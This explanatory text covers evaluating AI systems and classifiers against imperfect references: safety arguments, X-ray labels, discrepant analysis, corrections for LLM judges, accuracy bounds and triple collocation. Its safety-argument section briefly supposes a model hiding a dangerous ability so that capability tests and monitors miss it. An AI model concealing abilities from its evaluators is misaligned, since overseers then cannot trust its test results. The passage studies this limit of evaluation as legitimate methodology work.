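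*Experts with more information* are the closest equivalent of a field visit when the question is what somebody meant. Mathematicians use "Fourier transform" for more than one thing, and papers don't always make clear which. When Browning and colleagues couldn't tell what a theorem meant, they asked the people who had written it. A more senior mathematician reading the same paper would have had more skill but no more information about the intended meaning. But authors can misremember, and they have an interest in their theorem being true.

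### Outputs that have no such check

A safety argument is a written case that an AI system is safe enough for some purpose. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it failed every test of dangerous abilities, the tests would have revealed any such abilities, and a monitoring system would catch misuse. An outsider can check the first claim by rerunning the tests, and can test the third by staging some misuse and counting how often the monitor catches it, which is a form of planting errors. But rerunning the tests can't check the second claim, because a model that hid a dangerous ability would produce the same results as a model without it.

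Lean can't settle this, because nobody knows how to state "safe enough" formally. Even in pure mathematics, many results have yet to be stated formally. Browning and colleagues rated the main theorems of 207 papers by how hard they would be to state in Lean, and they have not yet stated any of the 74 in the two hardest grades. Mathlib still lacks the basic definitions for some areas.

Outcomes don't help much either. They are seen only after release, when the harm may already be done, and a good record is weak evidence of safety. If serious accidents happen at random, a year without one is compatible with an average rate of three a year at the 95% confidence level.

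An evaluator can at least split a safety argument into separate claims and note the best available check for each. Some claims will rest on expert judgment alone, and a reader should be able to see which ones. Experiments that withhold a known answer from the judge can test how far people can be trusted on such claims.

### Fifty knee X-rays and two sets of labels

A new panel of experts is often the only check an evaluator can get. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much a finding can depend on which experts supply the labels.

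Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI system, and the order varied. In the AI session, students recorded their own answer, then saw the AI's answer with a confidence score and a heat map, and could change their minds. The AI was deliberately mediocre. The X-rays came from a public collection, and the AI's answers matched the collection's labels on 35 of the 50. The AI had also learned from that collection's labels, so it might well have picked up their mistakes.

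Scored against the public labels, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a clearly significant gain (*p* = 0.002).

A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the same X-rays on the standard scale from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe), without seeing the public labels, the AI's answers, the students' answers or one another's grades. Grades of 2 and above count as osteoarthritis, and grade 1 is doubtful. After meeting to settle disagreements, the panel gave 23 of the 50 images a grade of 1. On the other 27, AI help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant (*p* = 0.178). Both figures look high because 21 of those 27 knees had osteoarthritis, so a student who always answered "yes" would have scored 77.8%.

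The data don't show that bad labels created the benefit, because a significant result and a non-significant one don't necessarily differ. AI help multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.23 under the public labels and by 1.16 under the panel's, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Two secondary tests also found a small benefit under the panel's labels (*p* = 0.037 and 0.046).

Most of the drop came from leaving out the doubtful images. On the remaining 27, the gain was not significant under the public labels either (*p* = 0.087). The researchers also compared each student's answers before and after seeing the AI's. The AI raised agreement with the public labels by 7.7 points on the 23 doubtful images and by 2.5 points on the others. Much of its apparent help therefore came from moving students toward the public label on X-rays that the panel could not classify.

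In this set, Baltay and colleagues did not find the shared error they had suspected, in which the AI and the public labels both overlooked disease. The panel moved five images from healthy to osteoarthritis and none the other way, and the AI had called three of those five diseased. On the 27 clear images, the AI was right 20 times by the public labels and 21 times by the panel's. The public labels therefore scored it slightly too low, as the identity from earlier predicts for a system that repeats fewer than half of the reference's errors. This result is weak evidence about the AI in general, because the researchers had chosen the images to include a fixed mix of its mistakes.

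The panel's grades can also be wrong. Before the meeting, the three readers' agreement on the five grades had a kappa of 0.181, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For disease versus no disease, kappa was 0.381. Images with identical initial grades sometimes received different final ones. The panel's grades were also more severe on average than the public labels (1.43 against 1.22), so its members may simply have used different thresholds. Baltay and colleagues claim only that their conclusions differed between two sets of expert labels, not that the second set was right.

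Their caution is justified, because the panel looked at the same X-rays. It read them more carefully and used a new procedure, which is the kind of check that Stehman and Foody accept, but it had no new information about the knees. An MRI scan, or a record of how each knee developed over the next few years, would have been closer to a field visit.

Secondary findings were even less stable. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate under the public labels, but the association reversed and was no longer significant under the panel's labels.

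### Items with no determinate answer

Leaving out the 23 doubtful X-rays was only one of the options. Guidance on diagnostic tests from the US medical regulator, the FDA, warns that discarding a test's unclear results will probably bias the estimates. It suggests calculating the results twice, counting the unclear cases as positive the first time and as negative the second. The same approach works when the reference is what's unclear, and Baltay and colleagues used it:

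| The 23 doubtful images | AI correct | Effect of AI help on the odds of a correct answer | Wrong AI answers that students accepted | Of these, missed disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 21 of 27 (78%) | × 1.16 (*p* = 0.18) | 107 | 107 |
| Counted as healthy | 35 of 50 (70%) | × 1.02 (*p* = 0.84) | 354 | 107 |
| Counted as diseased | 30 of 50 (60%) | × 1.11 (*p* = 0.27) | 533 | 533 |

AI help gave no significant benefit under any of the three rules, so that result is fairly robust. But the kind of mistake that students accepted depends on the rule. If the doubtful knees are counted as healthy, students mostly accepted false alarms. If they are counted as diseased or left out, students accepted only missed disease. A researcher who reported just one of these rows could give a hospital the wrong warning.

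Some items are unclear only because the available evidence is inadequate. A better scan may settle an uncertain reading of a knee, and the ambiguous theorems became clear once somebody asked their authors. Independent verification should start with these items. Other items, such as whether a borderline joke is offensive, have no single right answer whatever the evidence. Adding experts won't resolve them, and forcing a majority vote turns a real disagreement into a label that looks like a fact.

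For AI outputs, it makes sense to let labelers answer "can't tell" and give a reason, and to set the scoring rule before anyone sees the systems' results. The report should then state how many items were indeterminate and give the score under each reasonable rule. A score on the clear items alone is useful, but those items are usually the easy ones, and the FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use.

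### Why rechecking only the disagreements misleads

The X-ray panel regraded all 50 images. Many evaluators economize by sending an expert only the items on which the system and the reference disagree. Medical researchers call this *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against using it to revise a test's results. Its guidance gives an example with 220 people, a new test and an older, imperfect one:

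| New test | Older test | People | Who really have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The two tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. Suppose researchers apply a perfect third test to the nine disagreements. The new test is right about eight of them, so the researchers correct the older test's results in those eight cases. Agreement rises to 219 people, or 99.5%, and the new test now seems to find 45 of 46 cases of the condition.

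The new test actually finds 44 of 51, or 86%. Both tests were wrong in the same way on seven people, and nobody looked at those cases because the tests agreed. The new test's true accuracy is 96.4%.

Like the second review of the French land cover map, this procedure can raise the score but never lower it. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the score.

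The remedy is to recheck a random share of the agreements as well, and to weight the results to account for the sampling. In this example, a random 50 of the 211 agreements would have had an 85% chance of including at least one of the seven shared errors. The FDA adds that the third test must itself be a proper reference standard. Rerunning either of the first two tests would give no useful information about their accuracy.

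Disagreements alone are enough to show which of two sources is more accurate, because both sources score the same on every other item. The new test is right on eight of the disagreements and the older one on one, so the new test is right for seven more of the 220 people, a lead of 3.2 percentage points. But the disagreements reveal only one of the new test's eight errors and eight of the older test's 15. Someone who saw only the disagreements would think the new test makes an eighth as many mistakes as the older one, when it makes about half as many.

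## Correcting a score for known label errors, and bounding it when the overlap is unknown

Independent checks of a few hundred outputs show how often a judge errs. An evaluator can then use those error rates to correct the judge's score on thousands of outputs that nobody has checked.

Let *a* be the judge's approval rate, *s* its sensitivity, β its false approval rate and θ the system's true accuracy. As before,

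*a* = *s*θ + β(1 − θ) = β + (*s* − β)θ

A system that got everything wrong would still have a share β of its outputs approved, and each extra point of true accuracy adds only *s* − β points to the approval rate. The correction subtracts β and rescales what is left:

θ = (*a* − β)/(*s* − β)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose a judge approves 80% of a system's outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.95. If its false approval rate is 0.30, the true accuracy is 0.50/0.65, or 77%. If the false approval rate is 0.50, the true accuracy is 0.30/0.45, or 67%.

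The result can depend on very few checks. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues correct the HIV rate from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and falsely flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% without that one false positive, and below zero with a second.

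A corrected value below 0% or above 100% means the error rates don't fit the data. If a judge approves 25% of a system's outputs, its false approval rate on those outputs can't be 30%. The validation sample may have been too small, or, as Edwards and colleagues warn, its items may not resemble the ones in the main study.

### Correcting an error matrix

Sometimes the evaluator knows the reference's error rates and wants to find the classifier's. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) developed a method for doing this with medical tests. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* recommends their method for maps when the errors are known and independent.

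Foody's simulation of 1,000 items shows how the correction works. The reference was right on 90% of each class, its errors were independent of the classifier's, and the classifier's apparent recall was 50%. The classifier called 260 items positive, and the reference labeled 90 of those positive. If *x* of the 260 are truly positive, then 0.9*x* + 0.1(260 − *x*) = 90, so *x* = 80. The reference labeled 180 items positive in the whole sample, and the same calculation gives 100 true positives. The corrected recall is 80/100, which matches the true value.

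With fully shared errors, 170 of the 260 items had positive reference labels. The same equation then gives *x* = 180 and a recall of 180%, which is impossible. With a weaker overlap, the error is harder to notice. If the classifier had repeated 26 of the reference's 90 false alarms instead of the 18 expected by chance, 98 of the 260 items would have had positive reference labels, and the corrected recall would have been 90%, which is plausible but wrong.

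### Calibrating a judge against people who share its errors

Rogan and Gladen's formula needs no assumption about independent errors, because it involves only one source of verdicts. But it does need the judge's real error rates, and evaluators usually measure those against human labels. Here is an invented case with 2,000 outputs, half of them right:

| | Right, people approve | Wrong, people approve | Wrong, people reject | Total |
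|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 950 | 250 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Judge rejects | 50 | 0 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 750 | 2,000 |

The judge approves 300 of the 1,000 wrong outputs, so its false approval rate is 30%. The human labelers also approved 250 of those 300, so measured against their labels, the judge seems to approve only 50 of 750 wrong outputs, or 6.7%. Its measured sensitivity is 96%. The corrected accuracy is therefore (0.625 − 0.067)/(0.96 − 0.067) = 62.5%, but the true accuracy is 50%.

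The corrected score of 62.5% equals the human approval rate. This always happens when the evaluator measures the judge's error rates on the same outputs, because the correction then treats the human verdicts as the truth. (The judge's raw approval rate is also 62.5% here, but that is a coincidence.) Reusing the measured rates on a weaker system produces a larger error. If the system is right only 20% of the time and the judge's real error rates stay the same, the judge approves 43% of its outputs, and the correction lowers this only to 41%.

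Choi and colleagues explain that an evaluator who knows the error rates of the human labelers can correct the human approval rate directly. In the example, people approve 62.5% of all outputs, including every right one and 25% of the wrong ones, so the true accuracy is (0.625 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 50%.

Recovering the judge's error rates also requires the judge's verdicts and the human verdicts to be independent once the truth is fixed. The example breaks this condition, and the equations give the judge an impossible sensitivity of 118%. If the human labelers' reliability is unknown, one human label per output is generally not enough to determine the system's accuracy. Choi and colleagues treat this case only in theory, because their experiments use multiple-choice questions and take the stored answers as correct.

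### When two models share one correction

In Fiedler's tests, the judge Mistral Large approved 72.3% of Gemma 3 12B's answers to law questions, although only 33.4% were right. Correcting the judge's score with the refined version of prediction-powered inference lowered the estimated accuracy to 36.7%.

On the same answers, Rogan and Gladen's formula gave 35.1% with error rates measured on another model's answers and 1.9% with rates measured on Gemma's own. The judge could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so *s* − β was only about 0.14, and dividing by such a small number magnifies chance errors. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by giving an uninformative judge little weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* likewise reports that the method's advantage is greatest when the judge is close to guessing.

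The formula has one attraction, which is that its error rates seem to belong to the judge. An evaluator could measure them once and reuse them for every new model. When two models share the same rates, β cancels and

corrected gap = raw gap/(*s* − β)

The correction can therefore widen the gap but can't reverse its direction. On the biology questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts had reversed the ranking of Gemma and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrongly putting Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened this false deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval far from zero.

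The size of the error follows from the difference between the judge's rates on the two models. If an evaluator corrects model A's score with rates measured on model B, the estimate of A's accuracy is off by

[θ_A(*s*_A − *s*_B) + (1 − θ_A)(β_A − β_B)]/(*s*_B − β_B)

Gemma and Qwen nearly tied on the mathematics questions, but Mistral Large's sensitivity was six points lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, and its false approval rate was six points higher. The formula then puts Gemma's score about five and a half points too low, which accounts for most of the error Fiedler observed. The shared correction widened Gemma's apparent deficit from 4.6 points to 8.9. The difference in *s* − β between the two models was not statistically significant, so there was no clear warning of this error.

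Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer in biology, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference with each model's own labels did better. It was close to the truth in mathematics, and in biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true lead. All of these biology estimates rest on one random split of the questions, so an unrepresentative split may have skewed them all. Fiedler's judges saw only each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, so some of their apparent mistakes may have been correct rejections of bad reasoning that led to a right answer.

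In remote sensing, an interpreter who works blind has the same error rates whichever map the labels will test, so one correction can work for several maps of the same area. But a judge who reads the output can be more easily fooled by one system than by another, and the judge's error rates may change again with the next version of the same model. Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − β for each model with a confidence interval, along with the difference between models. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out a shared correction, but a small difference doesn't prove that the models can safely share one.

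### Does a corrected judge save any work?

The corrected estimate inherits the uncertainty of the error rates. If the judge rates *M* outputs, and the evaluator has measured *s* on *n*₁ right outputs and β on *n*₀ wrong ones, then approximately

standard error = √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*M* + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − θ)²β(1 − β)/*n*₀) / (*s* − β)

For the judge that approves 80% of outputs, with *s* = 0.95 and β = 0.30, the corrected accuracy is about 77%. With 10,000 verdicts and checks of 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, its standard error is 3.1 points, and a million verdicts would lower it only to 3.0. Checking 200 random outputs directly, without the judge, also gives a standard error of 3.0 points. At 77% accuracy, an evaluator would have to check over 400 random outputs to find 100 wrong ones.

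Choi and colleagues made this comparison for eight models, each judging the other seven on MMLU-Pro. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than checking the answers directly in only six of the 56 pairings, even without counting the work of finding enough wrong outputs. On a similar test with images, it took fewer in none of them. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 31% fewer labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet calibrating it would take four times as many labels as checking those answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions, so a judge that approved every answer would have been correct almost as often as Claude Sonnet 5.

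*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found a similar problem when it recalibrated AI judges' scores to match workers' ratings. Recalibration removed nearly all of the average bias, but the share of acceptable work implied by the new scores was still off by a median of 10.7 points. Calibrating that share directly cut the overall error to at most 0.1 points. A constant that didn't use the judge's scores did about as well, so the low error was not evidence that the judges could tell good work from bad.

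### The range when the overlap is unknown

An evaluator often knows roughly how many reference labels are wrong, but not which of those items the system also gets wrong. The score then gives only a range for the true accuracy.

Take items with two possible answers, and let *D* be the share on which the system and the reference disagree. As before, *r* is the reference's error rate and *w* the share of its errors that the system repeats. By the identity for shared errors, the system's own error rate is

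*e* = *D* + *r*(2*w* − 1)

If the system repeats every reference error, *w* = 1 and *e* = *D* + *r*. If it repeats none, *w* = 0 and *e* = *D* − *r*. When *r* is larger than *D*, it can't avoid them all, because it disagrees with the reference on only a share *D* of the items. It must repeat at least *r* − *D*, and its error rate is then at least *r* − *D*. In every case

|*D* − *r*| ≤ *e* ≤ *D* + *r*

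Suppose a system scores 90% against a key that is 90% correct, so that *D* = *r* = 0.10:

| Share of the key's errors that the system repeats | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A quarter | 95% |
| Half | 90% |
| Three quarters | 85% |
| All | 80% |

Assuming independent errors would give a single corrected score, here 100%, because only a perfect system would then score as high as 90% against this key. An evaluator who applied the standard correction without considering overlap would therefore report the highest value in the range.

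The same limits hold with more than two answers. *ALIVE* (2026), which is about choosing which data sources to exclude, proves that a source's rate of disagreement with the majority differs from its true error rate by at most the majority's error rate. It also points out that a source can disagree with the majority because it alone is right.

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible limits for sensitivity and specificity, and gets the same range of 80% to 100% in an example with these numbers. If the new test is more likely than not to repeat the reference's mistakes, the range shrinks to 80–90%, and the system's true accuracy can be no higher than its apparent accuracy. The assumption that it repeats those mistakes more often than not is easy to defend for an AI judge trained on the same labels used to score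 it.

### A COVID test with a narrow range

The limits can be tight enough to be useful. Obradović applied them to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test that the manufacturer had compared with laboratory PCR tests. Both tests use nasal swabs, so both are likely to miss an infection if the virus is absent from the sampled spot.

BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR found. Suppose PCR finds 90 of every 100 infections and never gives a false positive. BinaxNOW then finds about 76 of those 90. It might also find some of the ten that PCR missed, but only about four at most, because few people tested positive on BinaxNOW alone. The true miss rate is therefore between 20% and 23.9%, higher than the published 15.4%.

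The US regulator had initially asked for a sensitivity of at least 80%. The apparent sensitivity of 84.6% met that requirement, but the corrected range is 76.1% to 80%, so at best the test only just meets it. This conclusion depends on the assumed 90% for PCR, which Obradović took from other studies.

When the reference's error rate is uncertain, the evaluator can calculate the limits for each plausible rate and report the range from the lowest limit to the highest. In the earlier example, if the key's error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses limits of this kind when estimating a model's failure rate from a small verified sample and many AI verdicts.

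Direct ratings of work that nobody can verify are the hardest case and matter most for scalable oversight. If raters never reject correct work but approve an unknown share of incorrect work, an 80% approval rate means only that true accuracy is at most 80%. If an evaluator could also show, perhaps by planting errors, that raters approve at most half of incorrect outputs, true accuracy would be at least 60%.

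### Narrowing the range with a verified sample

Shared errors occur only on items where the system and the reference agree, so checking those items narrows the range of possible accuracy most. Suppose the test with *D* = *r* = 0.10 has 10,000 items. The evaluator draws 300 of the 9,000 agreements at random, verifies them independently and finds that 15 (5%) are wrong. Shared errors then make up about 4.5% of all items. If 10% of the reference labels really are wrong, the system repeats 45% of those errors and its true accuracy is about 91%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is now roughly 85% to 95% instead of 80% to 100%.

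Checking 100 of the disagreements as well removes the need to assume anything about the key. If the system is wrong in 45 of them, its estimated error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 45% = 9%. The estimated accuracy is again 91%, but the 95% confidence interval runs only from about 88.6% to 93.4%. This is the stratified estimate from earlier, with agreement and disagreement as the strata, and it fails in the same way if the checkers share the blind spot.

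### What to report

A report on the unverified test should start with the raw score of 90%, followed by the assumed error rate of the key and the reason for believing it, the assumption about overlap, and the resulting range of 80% to 100%. Readers also need to know whether a decision depends on where in that range the true accuracy falls. If a company requires 85% accuracy, the system passes unless it repeats more than three quarters of the key's errors. The company can then debate whether that much overlap is plausible, which is easier than debating an unexplained margin of error.

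The report should give a confidence interval as well as the range, because the range doesn't account for sampling error. With 1,000 test items, the 10% disagreement rate has a margin of about two points either way, which extends the range down to 78%. A larger test would shrink that margin, but not the 20 points of uncertainty that come from the unknown overlap.

Correct labels for the items on which two systems disagree are enough to show which system is more accurate, but not always which has the higher F1. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them positive. The systems disagree on three items, one of which is positive. System A calls all three positive and system B calls them all negative, so B is more accurate. Both systems also call three other items positive. B has the higher F1 (0.86 against 0.80) if those three calls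 are right, but A does (0.20 against 0) if all three are wrong.

The paper calculates the best and worst cases for the F1 gap and accepts a choice only if it holds for any values of the missing labels. Otherwise, the evaluator must also label some of the agreements. In tests on 3,200 pairs of models, accepting any model within 0.01 of the best F1 reduced the number of labels needed.

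## Estimating accuracy when no label can be trusted

Every correction so far has needed either some items with known answers or an assumed error rate for the reference. Some statistical methods are meant for evaluators who have neither. The evaluator collects verdicts on the same items from several fallible sources, counts how often the sources agree, and estimates each source's error rate from those counts. For categorical verdicts, statisticians call these methods *latent class models*, because each item's true class is latent, or hidden. For continuous measurements such as wind speed and soil moisture, remote sensing specialists use a related method called *triple collocation*.

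### How agreement can reveal accuracy

Take three judges who give yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose that yes and no are equally common among the true answers, and that judge *i* is right with the same probability, *p*ᵢ, on both. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens at the rate

*A*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

which is the same as

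2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

One agreement rate can't separate two unknown accuracies. With a third judge there are three agreement rates and three unknowns, and

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1)

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make judge 1 right only 10% of the time, so the evaluator has to assume the judges do better than a coin toss.

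Real classes are rarely balanced, and judges often err more on one class than on the other. Dawid and Skene published a general version in 1979 that allows for both. With yes-or-no verdicts from three judges, it has seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three false approval rates. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. That is just enough. The usual procedure is:

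1. Start by estimating each item's true class from the share of judges who chose it.
2. Treat those estimates as correct, and calculate each judge's error rates and the frequency of each class.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each class for each item, which gives reliable judges more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests are enough to estimate accuracy without a trusted label if doctors apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. The two populations together supply six independent numbers, which matches the six unknowns (two error rates for each test and the disease rate in each population). But each test must have the same error rates in both populations. For AI outputs, the two populations could be the work of a strong model and a weak one, but Fiedler's results show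 that a judge's error rates can differ a great deal between models.

### Volcanoes on Venus

Between 1991 and 1994 the Magellan spacecraft sent back more than 30,000 radar images of Venus, containing an estimated million small volcanoes. Marking them all by hand would have taken a geologist about ten years. A program could mark them instead, but nobody could visit Venus to check the program's accuracy.

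*Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images* (Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues, 1994) applied Dawid and Skene's model to this problem. Four geologists between them marked 269 possible volcanoes in four images. They graded each site from 1 (all the visible signs of a volcano) to 5 (none). The model gave more weight to the two cautious geologists than to the two who marked sites more freely. It also estimated that when one of the cautious geologists gave a 3, the true grade was most likely a 2.

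The researchers then scored both the program and the geologists against the inferred labels, counting a doubtful site as only partly a volcano. Conventional scoring, which treated every site on an agreed list as a definite volcano, had overstated the program's performance. Under the new scoring, the program's measured performance fell more than the geologists' did.

The independence assumption was doubtful because all four geologists had looked at the same radar images. If noise hid a volcano from all of them, it was not among the 269 sites, and the model could not add it. The step from grades to volcanoes also rested on opinion, so even a perfect estimate of the grades would not have confirmed that any site was a volcano. The geologists had agreed, after long discussion, that a grade 1 site had a 98% probability of being a volcano and a grade 3 site 60%.

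The paper explains the model for one geologist who labels the same sites several times, and assumes that the labels are independent given the true grade. That seems optimistic, since someone who mistakes a ridge for a volcano once will probably do so again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a latent class model that allows for correlated errors when one AI judge rates the same item repeatedly.

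### Three judges with the same blind spot

Suppose three judges all get the same 10% of items wrong because of a shared blind spot. On the rest, each judge is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. As before, the classes are balanced and the errors are symmetric. Each judge's true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

Any two judges agree on all the items in the blind spot, and on 82% of the others (0.9² + 0.1²). Their agreement rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.838. From this, the independence formula gives (2*p* − 1)² = 0.676, so the estimated accuracy is 91% and the estimated error rate is less than half the true one.

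The independence model fits the data well, so its fit gives the evaluator no warning. It predicts that all three judges agree on 75.7% of the items, which is exactly the actual rate, 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.9³ + 0.1³). On a yes-or-no item, either the three judges are unanimous and all three pairs agree, or they split two to one and only one pair agrees. The pairwise agreement rates therefore determine the three-way rate, and any model that matches the pairwise rates must also match the three-way rate.

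The model is most wrong about unanimous verdicts, which look the safest. It implies that about 0.1% of them are wrong, but the true figure is 13.3%. Measures of disagreement don't help either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a standard measure of panel disagreement, is zero for every unanimous panel, whether its verdict is right or wrong.

If a fourth judge had the same blind spot, the votes would differ slightly from what the independence model predicts. The four would split two against two on 4.4% of the items instead of the predicted 3.9%, a gap that takes thousands of items to detect. Even then, the evaluator would learn only that the independence model is wrong. Suppose that the 10% of items were instead so easy that every judge got them right. Every pattern of votes would be just as common as before, but each judge would be right 91% of the time instead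 of 81%. No method that uses only the votes can distinguish these two cases, however many judges there are. Yang and colleagues' theorem about repeated inspections describes a similar limit.

A more cautious approach is to find every set of accuracies consistent with the votes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) does this, including cases where the judges' errors are correlated. In the three-judge example, the average accuracy could be anything from 8%, if the majority is always wrong, to 92%, if it is always right, and only the upper limit is of much use.

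AI judges can share errors about as much as this example assumes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the judges were right 92% of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Given those two figures, the independence formula would estimate their accuracy at about 97%. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the judges matched the reference labels only 71% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.60. Those figures imply that they would agree with one another on about 84% of the pairs, from which the formula would estimate an accuracy of 91%. Some of that 20-point gap may come from wrong reference labels.

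Shared errors can also be biased toward one label. On the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the errors were labeling two sentences contradictory when they weren't.

### Triple collocation and the soil moisture evidence

Triple collocation applies the same reasoning to measurements. Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025), in *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, set out the usual error model, in which source *i* reports

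*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*t* + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *t* is the true value, *a*ᵢ is the source's scale, *b*ᵢ is a constant offset and *e*ᵢ is its random error. If the errors are independent of one another and of the truth, two sources rise and fall together only because both follow *t*. The covariance of two sources, which measures how far they move together, therefore reflects only the truth, and

error variance of source 1 = Var(*x*₁) − Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) × Cov(*x*₁, *x*₃) / Cov(*x*₂, *x*₃)

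The term after the minus sign is the part of source 1's variance that comes from the truth. It has the same form as the formula for the three judges.

Suppose that the true soil moisture has a variance of 16, that all three sources have a scale of 1, and that their error variances are 4, 9 and 1. Every covariance is then 16. Source 1 has a total variance of 20, and the formula correctly gives 20 − 16 × 16/16 = 4. Now let sources 1 and 2 share part of their error, with a correlation of 0.5. This raises their covariance from 16 to 19:

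| | True error variance | Estimated error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Source 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Source 3 | 1 | 3.5 |

The formula treats the shared error as truth. The two sources that share it look more accurate than they are, and source 3, the most accurate of the three, looks less accurate than source 1. If all three sources shared the error, all three would look too accurate. A constant offset doesn't affect covariances, so the method would also miss any constant part of the error that the two satellite instruments shared in the Namibian desert.

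Soil moisture researchers can test the independence assumption where they have sensors in the ground. *Evaluation of Assumptions in Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis* (2014) did so at four heavily instrumented watersheds, with one product from radar, one from natural microwave emissions and one from a computer model of the land surface. Correlated errors between the products distorted triple collocation's estimates more than errors that depended on the true moisture did, and generally caused it to understate the products' random errors.

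Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of 24 soil moisture datasets using a new in situ network*, compared 24 products with 34 ground stations across about 10,000 square kilometers of northern China over 28 months. They applied triple collocation to every possible set of three products. The method tended to overstate how closely a product followed the true moisture and to understate its error. With any constant offset removed, the best product differed from the station average by less than 0.04 cubic meters of water per cubic meter of soil.

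The ground stations also have errors. Their sensors are nominally accurate to 0.03 on the same scale, although averaging many stations removes some of the error. Comparing a product with the stations adds the stations' errors to the product's, so triple collocation should give a somewhat lower figure even when it works properly.

If the assumptions hold, a product should get the same error estimate whichever two other products it is grouped with. In practice the estimates varied considerably, even when each set combined a radar product, a microwave emission product and a land surface model, which researchers consider the safest choice. An evaluator can compare these estimates without ground data. Widely different estimates show that an assumption has failed, but an assumption can also fail when the estimates agree, because all the sets may share the same error. Zheng and colleagues suggest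 averaging the estimates from several independent sets of three, but this wouldn't remove an error that all the sets share.

Another remedy is to add a fourth source, as in *quadruple collocation*. Four sources have six covariances, and the method needs only four of them to separate truth from error. It can use the spare ones to estimate a shared error. In the numerical example, suppose a fourth source has a scale of 1 and independent errors. The covariance of sources 1 and 2 should then be

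Cov(*x*₁, *x*₃) × Cov(*x*₂, *x*₄) / Cov(*x*₃, *x*₄) = 16 × 16/16 = 16

but it is 19, so the shared error accounts for the other 3. To do this, however, the researcher must already know which pair is at fault. The same six covariances would result if sources 3 and 4 shared an error and 1 and 2 did not, with slightly different scales. An error common to all four sources would still pass for truth.

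Balasubramaniam and Ruf used simulated ocean winds to measure how much error correlation the three-source method can tolerate. One source served as the reference for scale. When the errors of the other two were correlated, the estimates became unusable at a correlation of about 0.3 in one experiment and 0.5 in another. When the reference's errors were correlated with those of one other source, the estimates were off by less than 5% even at a correlation of 1. The formula treats all three sources alike, so the difference presumably arose because the simulated reference had very little noise.

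Sources with independent errors are hard to find in real data. The researchers compared wind speeds from three satellite instruments and a weather model at about two million matched points. The weather model had absorbed data from two of the instruments, and the developers of the third had used the weather model to build their algorithm. For every pair of sources, differences from a common reference were correlated, and the correlations changed when the researchers changed the reference.

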